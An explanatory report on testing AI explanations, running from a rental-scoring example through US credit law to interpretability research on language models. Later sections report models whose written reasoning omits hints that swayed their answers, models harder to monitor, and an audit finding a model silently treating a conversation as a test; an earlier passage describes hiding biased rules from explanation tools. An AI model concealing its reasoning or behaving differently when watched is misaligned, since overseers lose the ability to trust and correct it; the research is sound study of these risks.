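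In the rental example, the equivalent test replaces one input with its average. With the average four years of history, the applicant's probability rises to 0.98 and the landlord accepts. With the average 0.25 missed payments, it falls to 0.55 and the original decision does not change. This supports the explanation that the lack of history was the reason for the decision, at least compared with the average applicant.

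Researchers also alter the model and check whether the explanation changes. Julius Adebayo and colleagues did this for saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered to the model's output. If a map looks much the same after researchers randomise the model's weights, it can't be showing what the model learned.

This catches mistakes that the output doesn't reveal. Suppose the landlord sets the weight on rental history to zero. The applicant had no history, so the score is still 0.5 and the answer is still no. But the average applicant now scores only 0.2, and history contributes nothing to the difference between the two scores. A tool that still gave the lack of history as the reason would be wrong, even though the applicant's details and the decision are the same as before.

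These tests depend on nobody trying to cheat. Suppose a landlord's closed model gives applicants lower scores because of their neighbourhood. LIME tests the model on made-up applicants, some of whom look unlike any real person. Dylan Slack and colleagues showed that a developer can exploit this by wrapping the model so that it applies the biased rule to real applicants and a harmless one to the made-up ones. LIME then reports the harmless rule. Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues demonstrated "fairwashing", in which the developer presents readable models that approximate the closed one but are much fairer.

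An auditor who sees only explanations could miss both tricks. The biased rule still determines decisions about real applicants, so the auditor should also examine those decisions and, if possible, the model.

### Knowledge Limits

Phillips and colleagues found too little work on testing Knowledge Limits to review, which is unfortunate because the rental model fails this principle badly.

If someone typed the applicant's income ratio as 30 instead of 3, the score would be 14 and the probability above 0.99999, even though the applicant would be unlike anyone in the model's data. A rule that only checked confidence would accept this result, and so would the draft's "or". The final version's "and" also requires the input to be within the range for which the landlord built the model.

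The real applicant may also be a problem. If everyone in the training data had rented before, the data contain no evidence about first-time renters, and the model merely extends a straight line down to zero years. The landlord can't tell this from the probability of 0.62, which the model could produce whether 62% of similar tenants turned out to be reliable or there were no similar tenants. The landlord could test for such failures by submitting cases from outside the data and counting how often the system declines to answer or passes them to a person. This model would never decline, because its formula produces a score for any numbers.

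### People as a baseline

It would be unfair to demand more of a model than of the landlord it replaces, unless there is a good reason. Phillips and colleagues therefore assess people against the same principles, and conclude that people meet them only to a limited extent.

People can give inaccurate explanations of their own judgements. In studies of "choice blindness", people failed to notice that their choice had been swapped for another, and gave reasons for the one they had not made. People also misreport which facial features they use to recognise someone. Putting a judgement into words can make the judgement worse, particularly for experts whose skill has become automatic. People are better at knowing their limits. They estimate their general ability poorly, but their confidence in a particular answer predicts whether it is right at better than chance.

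This is a good argument against treating human explanations as the gold standard, but a weaker one for accepting bad explanations from machines. Much of the evidence concerns quick or intuitive judgements, such as recognising a face or choosing a jam, whereas a landlord with written criteria can check an application against them. Phillips and colleagues also cite brain activity that precedes awareness of a decision by up to ten seconds, but this finding has little bearing on a decision that takes an afternoon.

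Explanations of a model's decisions are also easier to test than explanations of a person's. Anyone with access to the model can rerun a decision thousands of times with one fact changed and everything else the same, which is impossible with a landlord's decision. It is therefore reasonable to expect more accurate explanations from an AI system than from a person.

### What the law requires

US credit law sets a minimum standard for how lenders explain rejections. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a bank that used the rental formula to decide on loans couldn't just tell a rejected applicant that the score was too low or that the application failed the bank's internal standards.

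The lender's duty to give accurate reasons is a limited legal version of Explanation Accuracy. According to the official commentary of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and more than four reasons are unlikely to help. "Insufficient rental history" would probably be enough. The bank would not have to disclose the −3.2 or that six months would have changed the result.

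The bureau amended Regulation B in April 2026. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) lists three main changes, none of them to the duty to give reasons. One effectively ends liability under the Act for disparate impact, where a neutral rule harms one group more than others. Applicants have lost that way to challenge a model, so accurate reasons are probably more important to them now.

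Bank examiners have no comparable rule about explainability. In May 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, named lack of explainability as one challenge of governing AI, according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026). The OCC issued a framework for its examiners on 4 November. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists explainability among the factors a bank could consider when it classifies the risk of a use. The OCC also acknowledges that opacity can make an outcome harder to explain, but the framework creates no enforceable requirements.

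The framework may hardly apply to an ordinary credit model. In a footnote, the OCC describes it as more applicable to generative and agentic systems, and refers examiners to the OCC's own model risk guidance for other systems.

The campaign group Better Markets complained that the OCC's framework does not address the risk of AI models rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, 2026). The group also wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision that involves AI. Regulation B already requires lenders to give reasons for a denial, and the framework doesn't change that. The complaint is stronger as a point about supervision, because applicants can't check whether a bank's reasons are true.

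## Explaining large language models: NIST's later guidance and mechanistic interpretability

Most of the methods in the previous section work best on a table with a few columns. A bank might instead give a language model an applicant's letter and bank statements and have it write a recommendation. The input would be thousands of words long, and the output would be prose.

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), usually called by its subtitle, the Generative AI Profile, is the framework's supplement for such systems. Under MEASURE 2.9, NIST suggests only two actions. One is to document the model, including its architecture, training data, assumptions and limitations. The other is to apply explanation techniques and record the results. The table below lists the five techniques NIST names, and its other columns describe how researchers normally use them.

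| Technique | What the tester does | What it can show | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual prompts | Changes one fact in the prompt and compares the outputs | Whether that fact affects the output | Outputs |
| Occlusion or term reduction | Removes words or passages and compares the outputs | Which parts of the input the output depends on | Outputs |
| Surrogate models | Trains a simpler model to imitate the original | Rough rules that reproduce the behaviour | Many outputs |
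| Gradient-based attributions | Calculates how a tiny change to each word's numerical representation would alter the output | Which words the output is most sensitive to | Parameters |
| Analysis of embeddings | Compares the lists of numbers that represent words or passages inside the model | Which words or passages the model represents as similar | Internal representations |

NIST offers these techniques as a response to confabulation, its term for confidently stated false content. Occlusion makes sense for this purpose. If the bank removes the statements from the prompt and the recommendation still gives the applicant's monthly income as $4,200, the model can't have taken that figure from the statements. But none of the five techniques reveals the steps between the input and the output, and NIST doesn't say what would count as a good result. The entry on explanation is so short probably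 because the working group behind the Profile concentrated on governance, content provenance, pre-deployment testing and incident disclosure.

### The federal research programme

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 acknowledged that technologists often can't explain why a language model produced a specific output. According to Breaking Defense, the Plan said this was one reason advanced AI is hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. It called for a research programme on interpretability, control of AI systems and adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to make a system fail). The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, would lead the programme, together with the National Science Foundation and NIST's AI centre.

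The result is a programme called AI Forge. Its organisers held a workshop in January 2026 with eight leading AI companies and chief AI officers from the Department of War (DARPA, 2026). They then asked US universities for information to help develop the programme, so they were still designing it in mid-2026.

One aim of DARPA's *AI Forge* is AI that its operators can understand, which is close to NIST's Meaningful principle. However, AI Forge is a national security research programme. It may eventually produce methods that NIST could recommend to a bank, but it isn't a substitute for the guidance in item 8.

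### How researchers look inside a model

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out the steps that the Profile's techniques miss. As a language model processes text, each of its artificial neurons produces a number, called an activation. Researchers with access to the model can record all these numbers, but they are hard to interpret because many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation has been superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so not every concept can have its own neuron.

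To get around this, researchers train a second model, called a sparse dictionary. In its basic form, it rewrites a list of activations *x* as a sum:

*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

Each *d* is a fixed pattern of activations, and each *f* measures how strongly that pattern is present. The training procedure rewards an accurate sum and penalises using many patterns at once, so nearly every *f* is zero for any given text. Researchers call the patterns features and name each one by reading the texts that activate it. A circuit is a set of features that affect one another.

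*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues) introduced a version that imitates what the neurons compute rather than just describing their activations. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, using 30 million features. For each prompt, the researchers drew an attribution graph, a diagram of how the active features influenced one another and the output.

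The graph describes the imitation, so the team had to test its findings on the original model. For example, the model correctly completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. According to the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". The team then suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated the California features. The answer changed to "Sacramento", which is good evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step.

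Despite its name, mechanistic interpretability mostly provides what NIST calls explainability. A graph of the Dallas example shows how the model arrived at "Austin", but not what that answer means for the user's task.

### Two explanations of 36 + 59

When Lindsey and colleagues had the model add 36 and 59, they found two sets of features working in parallel. In one set, which estimated the size of the answer, a feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60 led to a feature for sums near 92. In the other, which found the last digit, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 led to a feature for sums ending in 5. The model answered 95, which is the number ending in 5 that is nearest to 92.

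The team then asked the model how it had reached its answer. The reply was the method children learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9 to make 15, carry the 1, and add the tens to make 9. The researchers traced the sum again in this longer conversation and found the same features.

The schoolbook reply meets the Explanation principle, and almost anyone could understand it, but it fails Explanation Accuracy because it does not accurately describe the process. It is still a sound proof that the answer is 95, so a user who only wanted to check the sum could rely on it. But a plausible argument for turning down a loan is no use to an applicant who needs to know which facts actually led to the rejection.

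The researchers' explanation is more accurate, though they can't be certain of it either. Some of their evidence comes from an academic reference in which the model had to supply the year for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The volumes count from 1959, so finding the year again means adding 36 and 59, and the same feature for 6 plus 9 was active. When the researchers replaced it with a feature for 9 plus 9, the model's answer changed from 1995 to 1998.

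Lindsey and colleagues think the two explanations differ because the model learned to add and learned to explain addition in separate ways. It learned to explain by imitating explanations in its training data, and that process didn't require its explanations to match its own calculations. The studies of choice blindness found that people misreport their reasons too.

The model's explanations are sometimes accurate. In a medical example, the team described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had high blood pressure, a headache and abdominal pain. The model recommended asking about visual disturbances and gave preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, as the reason. The graph also contained features for preeclampsia, although the word was not in the prompt. When the team suppressed them, the model instead recommended asking about loss of appetite, which would fit a disorder of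 the bile ducts or gallbladder. The medical explanation was therefore broadly accurate, unlike the arithmetical one, but a physician could not have known this from the text alone.

These are favourable examples. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captures only a small part of what the model does. In another medical case, they couldn't tell from the graph why the model had recommended asking about chest pain. The method also takes as given the model's attention patterns, which control how information moves between words, so it can't explain why the model attended to one word rather than another.

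### What written reasoning leaves out

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues tested whether this reasoning discloses what influenced the answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time.

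For a lender, the equivalent of the hint might be the applicant's neighbourhood. If the model's written reasoning doesn't mention the neighbourhood, that is only weak evidence that the neighbourhood didn't affect the answer. A bank could repeat the experiment with its own prompts, because the experiment doesn't require access to the model's internals.

Both of those models are old, but newer ones may reveal even less. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

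### How a model comes to decline a question

Under the Knowledge Limits principle, a system should decline to answer when a question is outside its range. Language models sometimes do this, unlike the landlord's formula, and Lindsey and colleagues found part of the mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The researchers asked the model which sport Michael Batkin plays. The name was unfamiliar, and the model replied that it couldn't find a record of such a person. The features that lead to such replies seem to be active by default whenever a user asks something. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known entity" features, which suppress the default features and let the model answer. When the researchers artificially activated the "known entity" features for Batkin, the model named a sport, apparently at random.

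This mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the model lacks the answer. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous paper he didn't write. Some of the known-entity features were weakly active, and when the team suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. A bank testing for Knowledge Limits should therefore ask about obscure details of well-known employers as well as about employers that don't exist, because the second test alone would make the model look more cautious than it is.

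The team has found only part of the mechanism. Activating the features for unfamiliar names wasn't enough to stop the model from answering the question about Jordan, and many of the experiments worked only when the researchers pushed features far beyond their usual strength.

### The dispute over neurons

Since October 2026, researchers have debated whether they need dictionaries at all. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread the early evidence for superposition, some of which Cammarata had helped produce. One well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks this neuron detects a V shape common to both.

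Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units. Preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B suggest that roughly 90% of these units have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs. In a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, published in 2023, researchers could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons in an earlier model. Cammarata warns that the new percentage depends on how weak an activation must be for researchers to ignore it, and on what they count as one job.

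The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has firmer measurements. The researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the main groups of neurons in another Qwen model, and its prediction error (the "loss") rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write descriptions of individual neurons, which a judge model used to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would respond to a passage, when the alternative was random text.

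The Anthropic paper *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what activates neurons and what they contribute to the output. One neuron in a Llama model responds to two seemingly unrelated subjects, a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but promotes the word "John" for both. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

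Critics doubt how much this helps. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a forum post by inneratom-ai (2026), repeated the test of weak activations on 23 models. Within each of four families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each piece of text, but a greater number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

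Cammarata and Hilton could both be right, since someone could know what each neuron responds to without knowing how a vast number of them produce a recommendation about a loan. Neurons still have a practical advantage because they are already part of the model, so nobody has to train a dictionary first. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used neurons from models with public parameters to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

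### From complete explanation to monitoring

The largest teams have meanwhile scaled back their aim of explaining models fully. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team said it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular safety problems. Anthropic's team made a similar shift a year later. Lindsey writes that it now favours work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months, such as catching misbehaviour that doesn't show in a model's written reasoning and finding its cause.

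Some of that work uses tools that translate activations into ordinary sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool, built by training two language models. The first describes a list of activations in words, and the second tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the activations indicated that the model was treating a conversation as a test without mentioning this in its output.

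Sentences are much easier to read than a graph, so these tools come closer to meeting the Meaningful principle. But their training doesn't directly reward true descriptions. A description could contain enough information to reconstruct the activations and still include a false statement, which is why Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings by other methods. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools, but its team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

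### Testing a model from the outside

Most organisations rent access to a language model and can't see its activations. They can still use counterfactual prompts and occlusion. Because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt, they have to run each version of the prompt many times. Suppose a bank changes only the applicant's address, and the model recommends rejection in 62 of 100 runs with one address and 41 of 100 with the other. Chance alone would rarely produce such a large gap. With only ten runs of each, a difference of six rejections to four could easily arise by chance.

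The bank can also get information from the vendor. In the Profile, NIST suggests reviewing the model cards and similar documents that come with third-party models. The bank should ask whether anyone has examined the model's internals, which version they examined, and how often their method failed. If it needs to examine the internals itself, it can choose a model with public parameters.

A lender should not copy a language model's own explanation into a rejection letter without testing it, because US credit law requires the reasons to be accurate. It would be safer to have the model extract figures from the documents, have an employee check them, and calculate the score with a formula that people can read.

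### Whether to write these methods into guidance now

There is a reasonable case for doing so, because a model's written reasoning seems to be becoming a poorer guide to what it does, and methods that examine a model's internals have already found things in real audits that the output didn't reveal. Government buyers could also encourage vendors to do more of this work. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* recommends that federal agencies give priority to interpretable AI when they buy systems.

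The main argument against it is that the methods are changing too quickly. If NIST had recommended sparse dictionaries in March 2025, it would have had to reconsider by November 2026, and NIST revises its guidance slowly. Vendors might also present a few successful graphs as proof that they understand a model. And the research does little for people who aren't researchers. It can improve Explanation Accuracy and may help with Knowledge Limits, but when Tigges and colleagues tested their descriptions of neurons, they used another language model as the reader. A loan officer or an applicant needs something quite different and would have to take part in the tests.

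NIST could avoid most of these problems by specifying tests instead of methods. Anyone who claims to have explained part of a model's internals should be able to predict what will happen when they alter that part, and should report how many of their attempted explanations failed alongside those that succeeded. These requirements would apply equally to explanations based on neurons, dictionaries or later methods.
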